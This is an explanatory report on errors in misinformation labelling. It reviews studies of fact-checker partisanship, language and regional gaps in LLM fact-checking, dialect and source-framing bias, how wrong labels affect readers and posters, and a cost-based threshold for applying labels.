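### Are the fact-checkers themselves slanted?

Critics on the right make the more basic objection that if fact-checkers lean left, their verdicts will make Republicans look less truthful than they are, and every study that relies on those verdicts will repeat the error. These critics also say that fact-checkers pick more Republican claims to check.

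Slanted verdicts lead directly to wrong labels. If fact-checkers are instead slanted in choosing which claims to check, they mostly miss misinformation on the favoured side, but they also wrongly label more posts on the other. Suppose fact-checkers examine 1,000 accurate Republican claims and 500 accurate Democratic ones, and wrongly rate 5% of each group false. Republicans then get 50 wrong verdicts and Democrats 25, even though the fact-checkers judged every claim by the same standard.

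Defenders of the fact-checkers can cite several checks on their verdicts. The Republican panel is the most persuasive, because a left-wing slant can hardly explain why Republicans also distrusted the sites that Trump supporters shared. Mosleh and Rand's *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (2022) tested PolitiFact more directly. It found that people who followed politicians with worse PolitiFact records also shared news from outlets that balanced panels of ordinary people rated as lower quality, even after adjusting for ideology. Results from Community Notes and Grok lean in the same direction as the fact-checkers' verdicts.

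These checks are less independent than they look. The panels judged websites, and the Park audits show that a website's rating can be a poor predictor of an article's accuracy. Nudo and colleagues point out that Community Notes contributors often cite professional fact-checkers. A chatbot with web search can find the same fact-checks. Mosleh and Rand worked on most of the studies that support the defence, so it would be useful for other teams to repeat them.

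The replies are weaker on how claims are chosen for checking. *Request a Note* (2025) examined posts for which X users had requested a Community Note, and found that those by right-leaning authors were more likely to get one. *Request a Note* says this may partly reflect partisan choices by contributors and requesters. It could also mean that more of the right-leaning posts were misleading. Nobody can separate the two explanations by studying only posts that somebody chose to check.

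There is strong evidence that the American right shared more misinformation on Twitter and X in the periods studied. Bias in the verdicts could explain the whole difference only if it were large and Republican raters shared it. But even if the groups do behave differently, mistakes could still be unfairly distributed between them, and the critics' charge of unfairness has not been tested.

### What data would settle it

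The evidence lacks a false positive rate for each party, based on posts that were not selected for being suspicious. To measure it, an auditor would draw random posts by Republicans and Democrats, both labelled and unlabelled, and remove the author's name and any label. Reviewers from both parties would then check each post. The auditor would separately report the posts on which reviewers split along party lines, because those posts are central to the dispute about slanted verdicts. To test for bias in which claims get checked, the auditor would also compare the false posts in the sample with the false posts that fact-checkers or contributors picked.

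Anyone could do part of this now for X, because its notes are public. In the data that Renault and colleagues used, Republicans received 13,658 helpful notes and Democrats 5,911. Suppose the two parties wrote equally many accurate posts, and reviewers found 10% of the notes on Democrats' posts, about 591, to be wrong. The parties' false positive rates would then be equal only if about 4.3% of the notes on Republicans' posts were wrong. If 10% of those were wrong as well, an accurate Republican post would be 2.3 times as likely as an accurate Democratic one to get a false label. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, reviewing about 320 notes from each side would give an 80% chance of telling a 10% error rate from a 4.3% one.

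Outsiders can't start the calculation for Meta's fact-check labels. They would need the number of labelled posts by each side's supporters and a random sample of those posts as they stood when Meta labelled them, and only Meta has both.

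## Evidence on languages, regions and communities

Nearly all the research on political groups concerns American politics and posts in English. A system that works tolerably well on those posts may do worse in Hindi or Romanian by wrongly labelling accurate posts more often, missing more false ones, or failing more often to give a verdict. Studies of language and region usually report one accuracy figure that combines these errors, so they rarely show whose accurate posts get labelled.

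Researchers have few true claims on which to test automated systems. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, gathered 137,393 claims that fact-checkers around the world had rated plainly true or plainly false, and 91% of them were false. Fact-checkers seldom write about accurate posts, so a test built from their archives measures missed misinformation much better than wrong labels on accurate posts.

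### Claims in 47 languages

Qazi and colleagues drew 5,000 of these claims in 47 languages, 2,033 of them true. They tested nine language models from 2024 or earlier, without web search, mostly by adding a question such as "Is this true?" in the claim's language. Annotators recorded a verdict only if the model plainly labeled the claim true or false. They put hedged answers and refusals in a separate category to distinguish wrong verdicts from missing ones.

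Only English, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi had enough claims to compare. Based on the paper's counts for eight of the models, 67% of answers about English claims gave a verdict, compared with 58% for Portuguese, 46% for Spanish and 30% for Hindi. The accuracy of the verdicts differed much less. Verdicts on Portuguese and Hindi claims were right less often than those on English claims, by up to 4.3%.

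The two gaps have opposite effects on the number of wrong verdicts. Suppose that verdicts are right 75% of the time in English and 71% in Hindi (invented figures, roughly in line with the reported gap). At the verdict rates above, the models would get about 17 of every 100 English claims wrong and 50 right, compared with 9 wrong and 22 right in Hindi. Someone posting in Hindi would run a lower risk of a wrong verdict, but Hindi readers would get far less help. In the study, most models gave wrong verdicts on a smaller share of non-English claims than English ones because they gave fewer verdicts.

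Qazi and colleagues also compared 1,000 claims about the Global North, meaning mainly Europe, North America and the richer parts of Asia and Oceania, with 1,000 about the Global South. Half of each set was true. Five models were less accurate on the southern claims, by 6.2% to 12.1%. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. The larger models also gave verdicts less often on the southern claims, with the rate falling by 22% to 28%.

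For GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, that caution more than made up for the lower accuracy, so they gave wrong verdicts on a smaller share of southern claims than northern ones. The two smallest Llama models kept answering and got more of the southern claims wrong. A platform that switched from a large model to a smaller, cheaper one could therefore replace missing labels in poorer countries with wrong ones.

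The regional results don't separate true claims marked false from false claims marked true, so they give no false positive rate for either region. The paper also calls a true claim marked false a "false negative", because it treats "true" as the positive answer, whereas for a misinformation label this error is a false positive.

### When a language only looks harder

Some studies report much larger gaps between languages. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims and was right in 73% of the verdicts it did give. The older GPT-3.5 answered more often, and its error rate ranged from 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German to 46% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian, which is about what random guessing would give on a true-or-false question.

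Some of that spread comes from the claims rather than the language. GPT-3.5 misjudged 41.2% of claims worded as facts and 21.3% of those worded as opinions, and it did worse on claims about the economy and environment than on those about health. A language whose fact-checkers mostly examine economic statistics will therefore look harder than one whose fact-checkers mostly examine health rumours. Saju and colleagues controlled for several such differences in a regression and still found a gap between languages. The odds of a right answer were 57% lower for Arabic claims than for English ones, and 42% lower for Polish ones.

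A model's error rate also depends on the mix of true and false claims it is tested on, so a low rate can hide a serious fault. A model that calls every claim false has an error rate of 5% in a language whose archive holds 95 false claims and 5 true ones, and 40% in a language with 60 false and 40 true. The rate is eight times higher in the second language, although the model wrongly labels every true claim in both.

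*The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) similarly warns about comparing results across languages. Some fact-checkers cover only local issues and others check whatever is going viral, so a model can even score higher in a language with little online text than in one with more.

*Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* uses 4,500 claims in nine languages from six language families. It assesses separately whether a model follows instructions, judges the claim, produces evidence and rates how much the claim needs checking, which helps to locate where a gap between languages arises. A model that understands a claim but answers in the wrong format produces no usable verdict, and an operator can fix that more easily than a failure to understand the language.

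### Good evidence in Greek and Romanian

A model might do badly in a language because it processes the language poorly or because the search finds little evidence. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, largely removed the second problem by giving the models the evidence. Each of 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian came with a professional fact-check of that claim, from which another model had removed the sentences that revealed the verdict. The two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are small and date from 2024.

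| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B correct | Qwen 2.5 7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 51% | 43% |

The collection contained no true claims, so these figures don't measure how often models wrongly label true claims as misinformation. When a model got a refuted claim wrong, it had labeled the claim as supported or the evidence as insufficient or conflicting. Shah's accuracy figures don't separate those outcomes.

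The translated rows are the most informative because they use the same claims as the rows above them. Translation raised Llama's score by 39 points on the Greek claims and 33 on the Romanian ones, so the language caused much of Llama's difficulty. Qwen gained only 4 and 8 points. Its remaining shortfall could be because the translation lost something, or because the Greek and Romanian claims were harder, since each language had its own set.

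The comparison with German is less reliable. Shah describes scoring only the claims that fact-checkers had refuted, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of claims out of all 190. This discrepancy has little effect on the English results, since 181 claims were refuted, but a large effect on the German results, since only 109 were.

Shah also changed details in the evidence sentences most relevant to each claim. In the harsher version of this test, Llama's score on English claims fell from 80% to 17%, about as low as its score on Romanian claims with intact evidence. Scores in a language can be low both because the model handles the language poorly and because the search returns unreliable pages.

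Translating claims before checking them takes little work, and *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* also found that translated prompts often did better than the originals. An operator should still test translation on accurate posts first. A translation that drops a "not" or makes a joke read as a serious claim could lead to a wrong misinformation label, and a test on Shah's claims could not have detected that error.

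All these tests used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed, though they probably haven't closed. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) asked models to write misinformation about different countries and found that they complied substantially more often in many languages with less online text, and for countries that score lower on the UN's Human Development Index. Writing falsehoods is a different task from judging them, but this result suggests that training and safeguards still vary by language.

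### How thin coverage causes errors

Fact-checkers are unevenly spread around the world. The table gives the count that Neumann and colleagues published in 2022.

| Continent | Fact-checking organisations | Per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 81 | 136 |
| Europe | 99 | 133 |
| Australia | 5 | 119 |
| South America | 39 | 90 |
| Africa | 34 | 25 |
| Asia | 87 | 19 |

These figures add up to 345 organisations. Saju and colleagues, relying on a 2021 source, put the total at over 400, together producing about 110,000 fact-checks a year. Both counts predate Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States, so they are a better guide to the archives that today's systems were trained on than to fact-checking in 2026.

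Whether people in places with little news coverage get more false labels depends on how the system works. Suppose someone in a small Romanian town truthfully posts that the tap water failed its lead test, and only the local newspaper has reported the result.

A matching system copies verdicts from existing fact-checks, so if nobody has checked a claim about a town's water, a post making that claim gets no label. Fewer fact-checks should therefore generally mean fewer labels, with more misinformation missed but fewer posts wrongly labelled. However, a post may be wrongly labelled if the system matches it to the nearest fact-check available, perhaps one debunking a rumour about lead in another town's water. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) studies two biases that could make this worse: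 models work better in languages such as English, and search systems favour some items over others. A system that keeps returning the same few well-known fact-checks will miss the local one, if one exists.

A language model fact-checker has to find newspaper reports before it can use them, but Neumann and colleagues point out that commercial search engines may push down sites with little traffic, however relevant they are. Reference works also vary by language. In one study that Neumann and colleagues cite, English Wikipedia's articles about famous people had more references and tended to be longer than the Polish ones. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* found that fact-checking with retrieved documents works inconsistently across regions because some have less information available.

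If the model finds nothing about the town's water, it should abstain. If it instead treats the lack of coverage as evidence that the story is invented, it will label a true post false, and it will do so most often in the places that journalists cover least. This is the most direct way that thin coverage leads to wrong labels. An operator can test for it by collecting, in each language, true local stories that only one small outlet has reported, and counting how many the system labels false.

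Sending the claim to a fact-checker abroad may not help. Neumann and colleagues warn that a Western organisation may lack the context to judge claims about other parts of the world. A fact-checker in another country might look for the lead result on a national website, not find it, and repeat the model's error.

Qazi and colleagues calculated that, at November 2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost $88.75 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which had relatively small regional gaps, and less than 10 cents with the smallest models. Organisations with small budgets are more likely to choose the cheap models, which were also the ones that kept answering when they were wrong.

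### The same words from a Chinese author

A model's judgement of a text can also depend on the text's stated author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings in total. One condition named no author. The others attributed the text to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, or to a language model. The text stayed the same across conditions, which made the study a very large paired test.

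With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. DeepSeek had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On politics and international relations the drops were bigger:

- DeepSeek: 24.4 points
- Grok 2: 14.2 points
- Mistral: 4.5 points (not statistically significant)
- o3-mini: 2.6 points

One example suggests why. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China Principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The score therefore depended on whether the statement suited its supposed author rather than on the argument. The effect varied by subject. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek gave slightly higher agreement scores to statements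 attributed to Chinese authors and slightly lower scores to those attributed to Americans.

It is hard to estimate from these results how often a model would wrongly label a claim, because the models rated how much they agreed with opinions, not whether factual claims were true. Naming an author can sway a model less on whether a lead test took place than on whether Taiwan should be independent. The study also measured the drops in agreement against texts shown with no author, and three of the four models agreed less with a text when told that they had written it themselves. Some of the drop for Chinese authors may therefore come from naming any author at all.

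The finding still gives an operator a reason to hide the author's name and nationality from a model that judges claims. When the speaker's position is real evidence, as when a water company reports its own test, the operator can give the model the position but not the nationality.

### Disability groups on Facebook

In *Disability misinformation on Facebook*, Prazak, Padovani and colleagues (2026) study posts closer to those a platform would label. They surveyed 886 people with disabilities and caregivers in one US state, and used the answers to choose 20 public Facebook groups and pages. From about 21,400 posts, they kept 1,407 that concerned disability and contained checkable information, such as instructions for applying to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. They checked these by hand against government websites, academic articles and similar sources, and found that about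 16% were false.

The researchers then classified the same posts with GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and the commercial product Originality.ai. For each Facebook group, they compared the share of posts that each tool labeled false with the share found false in the manual check. The shares from GPT-4o and o1 did not differ significantly from the manual ones, while Originality.ai performed substantially worse.

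A tool's share of flagged posts can match the manual check even when many of its labels are wrong. If 15 of a group's 100 posts are false, a tool that flags 15 accurate posts and misses all the false ones still reports the right share. With only 20 groups, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the tools and the manual check agree.

The researchers already have the data to calculate a better measure, each tool's false positive rate. Their manual check found roughly 1,100 accurate posts, and every tool gave a verdict on each one. A tool's false positive rate is the share of these posts it labelled "false". To find out whether the tools wrongly label posts from disability groups more often than posts from other groups, the researchers would also need comparable posts from elsewhere, such as benefits advice in pensioners' groups.

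Prazak and colleagues found that groups focused on developmental disabilities tended to share more misinformation, though the link was weak. This finding concerns the base rate of misinformation in those groups, and it gives no reason to expect that their accurate posts are wrongly labeled as misinformation more often.

### Race, dialect, gender and religion

The best-known evidence of unequal errors in moderation comes from software that detects toxic language. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The training data already contained this bias, because annotators had judged tweets in that dialect offensive more often. When annotators were told which dialect they were reading, they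 marked fewer of these tweets as offensive.

Neumann and colleagues cite similar errors on posts in which people say they belong to a minority, such as "I am gay". Later work has found the problem in other classifiers, including the hate speech classifier described earlier, which wrongly flagged harmless statements about Black people more often than those about any other group.

How far this applies to misinformation labels depends on what the software analyzes. Toxicity is partly a matter of wording, so a toxicity classifier can err by reacting to the dialect itself. A misinformation classifier that relies on writing style could make the same mistake, especially if it was trained on articles in standard English. When matching software can't connect a claim in dialect to the right fact-check, the post usually goes unlabeled, as the tests with Jamaican Patois suggested. A language model could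 make either kind of error, and tests that change only the dialect of accurate posts would show which is more common.

In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked users about removals of their posts and accounts. All three groups reported more removals than other users did. But conservatives' removals often involved material that broke the rules, including misinformation, while those of transgender and Black users often involved posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. Similar complaints can therefore have different causes, which a count of removals alone would not show.

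The survey covers removals for any reason and relies on what people remembered and chose to report. It can't provide a false positive rate for misinformation labels, because it has no count of each group's accurate posts and no independent review of the posts that platforms removed. It is still some evidence that platforms should investigate.

None of the studies above measures how the rate of misinformation labels on accurate posts varies with the author's race, dialect, religion or gender. *Disparities by design* (Schirmer, Walter and Horvát, 2025) argues that research on misinformation rarely considers social disparities and that much of it draws on people in rich Western countries. The false labels on Ukrainians' posts about the Kyiv monastery fire are a documented case of errors that fell mainly on one community, but nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many accurate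 posts were not labeled.

The last column of the table rates each study as evidence on whether false labels affect some groups more than others, which is a harder test than most of the studies were designed to meet.

| Group | Study | Error measured | Size of gap | Strength as evidence on false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi and Portuguese speakers | Qazi and colleagues | Missing verdicts, and wrong verdicts of both kinds | Verdicts in 67% of answers for English, 58% for Portuguese and 30% for Hindi; accuracy of verdicts up to 4.3% lower | Weak, though good on missing verdicts |
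| People posting about the Global South | Qazi and colleagues | Missing verdicts, and wrong verdicts of both kinds | Accuracy of verdicts 6.2% to 12.1% lower in five models | Weak to moderate |
| Speakers of 30 languages | Saju and colleagues | Wrong verdicts of both kinds | GPT-3.5 wrong on 12.5% of Dutch claims and 49.9% of Serbian ones | Weak, because the claims differ by language |
| Greek and Romanian speakers | Shah | Missed false claims and missing verdicts | Llama correct on 80% of English claims, 25% of Greek and 18% of Romanian | None, because the test had no true claims |
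| Authors from China | Germani and Spitale | Lower agreement with identical opinions | 2.6 to 24.4 points on international politics | Indirect |
| Members of disability groups | Prazak and colleagues | Difference between tools and manual checks in the share of false posts | Unknown, with no comparison group | None |
| Speakers of African American English | Sap and colleagues | Tweets marked as offensive | Up to twice as likely | Indirect, though strong on toxicity |
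| Black, transgender and conservative users | Haimson and colleagues | Removals that users reported | More than other users | Indirect |

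## What a false label does to readers and speakers

The harm from a false label depends on how it affects the people who see the post and the person who wrote it. Experiments with thousands of participants have measured the effect on readers. There is much less evidence about writers, and it consists mostly of platform rules and accounts from people whose posts were wrongly labeled.

### A wrong verdict on a true headline

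DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested how Americans react to a chatbot's fact-checks, including its mistakes. They recruited 2,159 people who matched the US population on gender, age, race, education and party, and showed everyone the same 40 political headlines. Half the headlines were true. Half favoured Democrats and the other half favoured Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

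In each group, some people saw only the headlines. Others always saw ChatGPT's assessment below the headline, could click to reveal it, or saw a fact-check written by a person. The researchers got the assessments by telling ChatGPT 3.5 that they had seen the claim and asking whether it was likely to be true.

The table compares people who always saw ChatGPT's assessment with people who saw none.

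| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in share who believed it | Change in share willing to share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant | +11.1 points |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant | Not significant |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |

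ChatGPT labeled a fifth of the true headlines false and gave uncertain verdicts on most of the rest. Those results are out of date, since the model dates from early 2023 and couldn't search for recent news, but people's reactions to its mistakes are less likely to have changed. Wrong "false" verdicts reduced the number of people who believed a true headline by about 13 in every 100 (the margin of error runs from 7 to 19). The 18 correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief, perhaps because fewer people believed those headlines to begin with.

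Overall, ChatGPT's assessments didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people did, widening the gap in belief between true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly by making people believe more of the true ones. The human and machine results aren't directly comparable, because the human fact-checks were always right and also commented on the publisher's reputation, and the researchers tested them a year later than the rest.

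The results are harder to interpret for the group that could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts. People who clicked to see them were 17 points less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT called false, but 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it correctly called false. The verdicts can hardly have caused the second difference. More likely, people clicked on headlines they were already inclined to believe.

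Four mislabelled headlines are little evidence for a general conclusion, and DeVerna and colleagues hadn't planned the breakdown by type of verdict in advance. But newer experiments suggest the same conclusion.

### The same mistake from a newer model

In two experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about them, and rated them again. The chatbot, GPT-5.1 with web search, had to begin with a verdict of True, False or Unverifiable. It correctly judged 80% to 91% of the true headlines, depending on the experiment and on whether the researchers had restricted it to left-leaning or right-leaning news sites.

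| Headline | Verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell by about one point, slightly more than when the verdict was correct. Readers trusted true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had more room to drop, which may explain the difference. They don't seem to have noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

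A small notice under a post would probably have less effect than this chatbot, which gave reasons, cited sources and answered questions. Some of the change could also come from rating the headlines twice, since no comparison group did so without the chatbot. But *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) found the same tendency with ordinary warning labels on headlines, in three experiments with 1,313 people.

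One possible explanation for why people believe false labels is that trusting labels is a sensible habit. Most of the warning labels people have seen so far came from humans and were correct, so following them usually works. If so, a false label does harm because people trust it based on the accuracy of other labels. A platform that mislabels posts often enough might eventually break the habit, and people would then ignore its correct labels too.

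Labels from software may be somewhat more persuasive than labels from other sources. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2025) found that warnings attributed to AI were modestly better than other warnings at countering false information, most clearly among people with little trust in news organisations. Horne tested only false information, but AI warnings would presumably also be more persuasive when wrongly applied to true posts.

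Studies conflict on how uncertain verdicts affect readers. In the ChatGPT experiment, these verdicts made false headlines more believable, while GPT-5.1's "Unverifiable" verdict mostly lowered trust in both true and false headlines. The wording may explain the difference, since ChatGPT often began with "It is possible that", which sounds like partial agreement. Operators therefore can't assume it is harmless to tell readers that a system couldn't reach a verdict.

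### Doubt that spreads to other information

A warning can also damage accurate information that it wasn't aimed at. Researchers who study eyewitness memory call this the tainted truth effect. In a political version of their experiments, run in April 2017, 434 Americans watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. Some then got a warning that parts of the article were inaccurate, even if every fact in it was correct. Everyone then took a test on 20 facts from the video.

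People who got no warning remembered 72% to 76% of the facts that the article had reported correctly, compared with 68% to 70% for people who got the warning. Both groups scored well above the 59% for people whose article hadn't mentioned the facts. Only one of the three comparisons behind these ranges was statistically significant, so the warning's effect on memory is modest at best. The warning more clearly reduced how credible people found the article.

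The warning was vague and covered a whole article, as many labels do. But even a narrower label can make readers doubt a true claim. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels that identify images as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to judge a true claim true when it came with a labelled image, although the label concerned only the image. So when Facebook restricted posts about the fire at the Kyiv monastery because of one doubtful picture, even a carefully worded notice about the picture might have led some readers to doubt the attack.

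Correct warnings can have a similar side effect. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite survey experiments in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. The experiments took place in 2022 in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, with about 2,000 people in each. Participants saw mock Facebook posts containing one of these measures, then rated the accuracy of other statements on a four-point scale.

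In the United States, a fact-check that emphasised who had made the false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. A version that emphasised the claim itself lowered belief in false statements by 0.37 and had no significant effect on true ones. In Poland, by contrast, the second version increased doubt about true statements, and in Hong Kong neither had a significant effect.

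Readers see far more true posts than false ones, so a loss of 0.11 on each true post can outweigh a gain of 0.35 on each false one. If nine posts in ten are accurate, the lost belief adds up to almost a full point for every false post. This comparison rests on two assumptions, that doubting a truth is as bad as believing a falsehood and that the doubt persists. In the American follow-up a week later, all the effects had disappeared, including the good ones.

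Readers already doubt many true posts. Wack and Warren examined posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, and some people ask it only to mock the poster, but Perplexity's model agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts in a sample. When people question a post on X, it seems about as likely to be true as false. A false misinformation label on one of the true posts would wrongly confirm their doubts.

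### False posts without a label

Labels can also mislead people about unlabeled posts. If a platform labels some false posts, readers may assume that it has checked the rest and found them accurate. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed with a mathematical model that even a perfectly logical reader should draw this inference to some extent.

Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines and expects half to be true. She thinks fact-checkers have examined half of them and correctly labelled every false one they found, so she expects labels on 25 of the 50 false headlines. That leaves 75 unlabelled headlines, 50 of them true, so the chance that an unlabelled headline is true rises from 50% to 67%. If she thinks fact-checkers examine only a tenth of headlines, it rises to just 53%. The effect therefore depends on how many headlines readers think have been checked.

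Pennycook and colleagues then tested the prediction on 5,271 Americans, putting a "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" tag on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of tagged headlines by about 0.03, while untagged headlines, both true and false, gained about 0.01. More than a fifth of the participants who were asked thought someone had verified the untagged headlines.

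In a second experiment, researchers put a bold red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and this time asked the 1,568 participants whether they would consider sharing them.

| Headline | No labels at all | Some "FALSE" stamps |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The implied truth effect is welcome for true posts, but it can outweigh the benefit of labels if most false posts go unlabelled. With the effects from the first experiment, overall belief in false posts would rise if fewer than about a quarter of them had a label. Real platforms may well label a smaller share than that, given how few false election claims got a Community Note in NewsGuard's study. But the calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same size however many posts are labelled, which is unlikely. Readers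 who hardly ever see a label have little reason to think that anyone has checked the other posts.

The second experiment's larger effect should be read with the same caution, because the researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, far more than any large platform checks. The AI-image study gives the idea some independent support, since its participants more often believed false claims when the image was human-made and therefore had no label. The effect is probably real, but its size on a live platform is uncertain because these were all survey experiments.

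Labeling true headlines as well as false ones can, in principle, remove the implied truth effect. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked the headline, and the effect disappeared and slightly reversed. Under X's rules, a Community Note confirming that a post is accurate can't appear on it, but Wack and Warren report that contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in their study.

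### What correct labels achieve

Labels can still reduce the sharing of false headlines. In the second experiment, the "FALSE" stamp nearly halved the share of people willing to pass on a false headline. Even counting the extra sharing of unstamped false headlines, the average participant was willing to share 3.4 of the 16 false headlines, about 30% fewer than the 4.8 when there were no labels. However, the experiment stamped a larger share of false headlines than real platforms do.

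Warning labels also work on people who might be expected to resist them. *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024) reports 21 experiments in which labels reduced belief in false posts and sharing of them, even among participants who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found that warnings worked regardless of the fact-checker's politics, and worked better on falsehoods that suited the reader's own side. Pennycook and colleagues' stamp likewise cut sharing more for false headlines that favoured the participant's party (17 points) than for other false headlines (11 points).

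*@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 participants in which fact-checks from the language models Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, reactions to Grok split along party lines, but reactions to Perplexity didn't.

He and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, caution that fact-checks sometimes have modest effects and may not remove a false belief in the long term. Still, the case for correct labels is about as well supported as anything in this field. But readers respond to wrong labels much as they do to correct ones, so the value of a labelling system depends heavily on its precision, and therefore on the threshold for applying a label.

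### What happens to the person who posted

A person whose true post is wrongly labeled first loses readers. EU users cancelled more than half of the shares that Meta's pop-up warning interrupted. Some would have changed their minds anyway, and most of the posts presumably deserved the warning. But if people can't tell a wrong label from a right one, a true post could lose shares at a similar rate.

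Those losses compound as a post spreads. Suppose 100 people try to share a resident's accurate post about a failed lead test, and each completed share leads one more person to try. If 60% cancel at each step, 40 shares go through in the first round, 16 in the second and 6 in the third. If nobody canceled, there would be 100 in each round. Demotion reduces the audience further because fewer people see the post. Most views come early, so an author who wins an appeal two weeks later may get the post restored but not regain the lost audience.

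If wrong ratings trigger Meta's 90-day penalty for repeat offenders, someone who posts once a day would have about 90 other posts demoted, however accurate they are. A single false label shouldn't trigger this penalty, but it can still stop a post from earning money, as happened with some accurate reports of the Kyiv fire. No published figure shows how much money the people who posted them lost.

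Damage to reputation is harder to measure. The closest measurement comes from the congressional video experiment, where a wrong warning made people rate an accurate article as less credible. That article had an invented reporter at a vaguely named newspaper, so readers had nothing else to judge it by. People who know an author may trust her despite the label, or they may remember the label longer than a stranger would. For a newsroom such as The Kyiv Independent, which depends on readers believing its reports, even a small loss of credibility could do serious harm.

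A false label can also change what people think of the platform. Serhii Shumylo suspected that Facebook was deliberately blocking reports of the bombing, which was understandable because he could see only the labels. His account and those of the Ukrainians in Australia show that people felt wronged, but not how common that reaction is.

It is also unclear whether people post less after a false label. Some might avoid the subject, some might leave the platform, and others might post more out of anger. Comparing labelled users with everyone else wouldn't settle this, because people who get labels probably posted more, and about more disputed subjects, before they were labelled.

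The Kyiv fault offers a better test. Meta attributes the wrong ratings to a technical error, so which accurate posts got a label may have depended partly on luck. Meta could take the people who posted accurate reports of the fire and compare how often those with and without a label posted over the next three months. It could analyze the accounts it demoted or cut off from earnings separately, to distinguish the effect of the label from that of the penalties. Outsiders can't run this comparison because they don't know which accounts received a label that Meta later removed.

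## Deciding when to label and how strongly

Better software can reduce both false labels and missed posts, but some posts will always be uncertain, and the operator has to decide which error to risk on them.

### A threshold based on costs

Let *p* be the probability that a post is false, C1 the cost of a false label and C2 the cost of a missed post. Labelling does harm only if the post is accurate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. Leaving the post alone does harm only if it is false, so that expected cost is *p* × C2. Labelling is cheaper when *p* × C2 is larger than (1 − *p*) × C1, which rearranges to:

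label when *p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a false label does four times as much harm as a miss, the threshold for labelling is 4/5, or 0.8. If the two errors do equal harm, it is 0.5. For a rumour that drinking bleach cures an infection, a miss might do four times as much harm as a false label, which would lower the threshold to 0.2.

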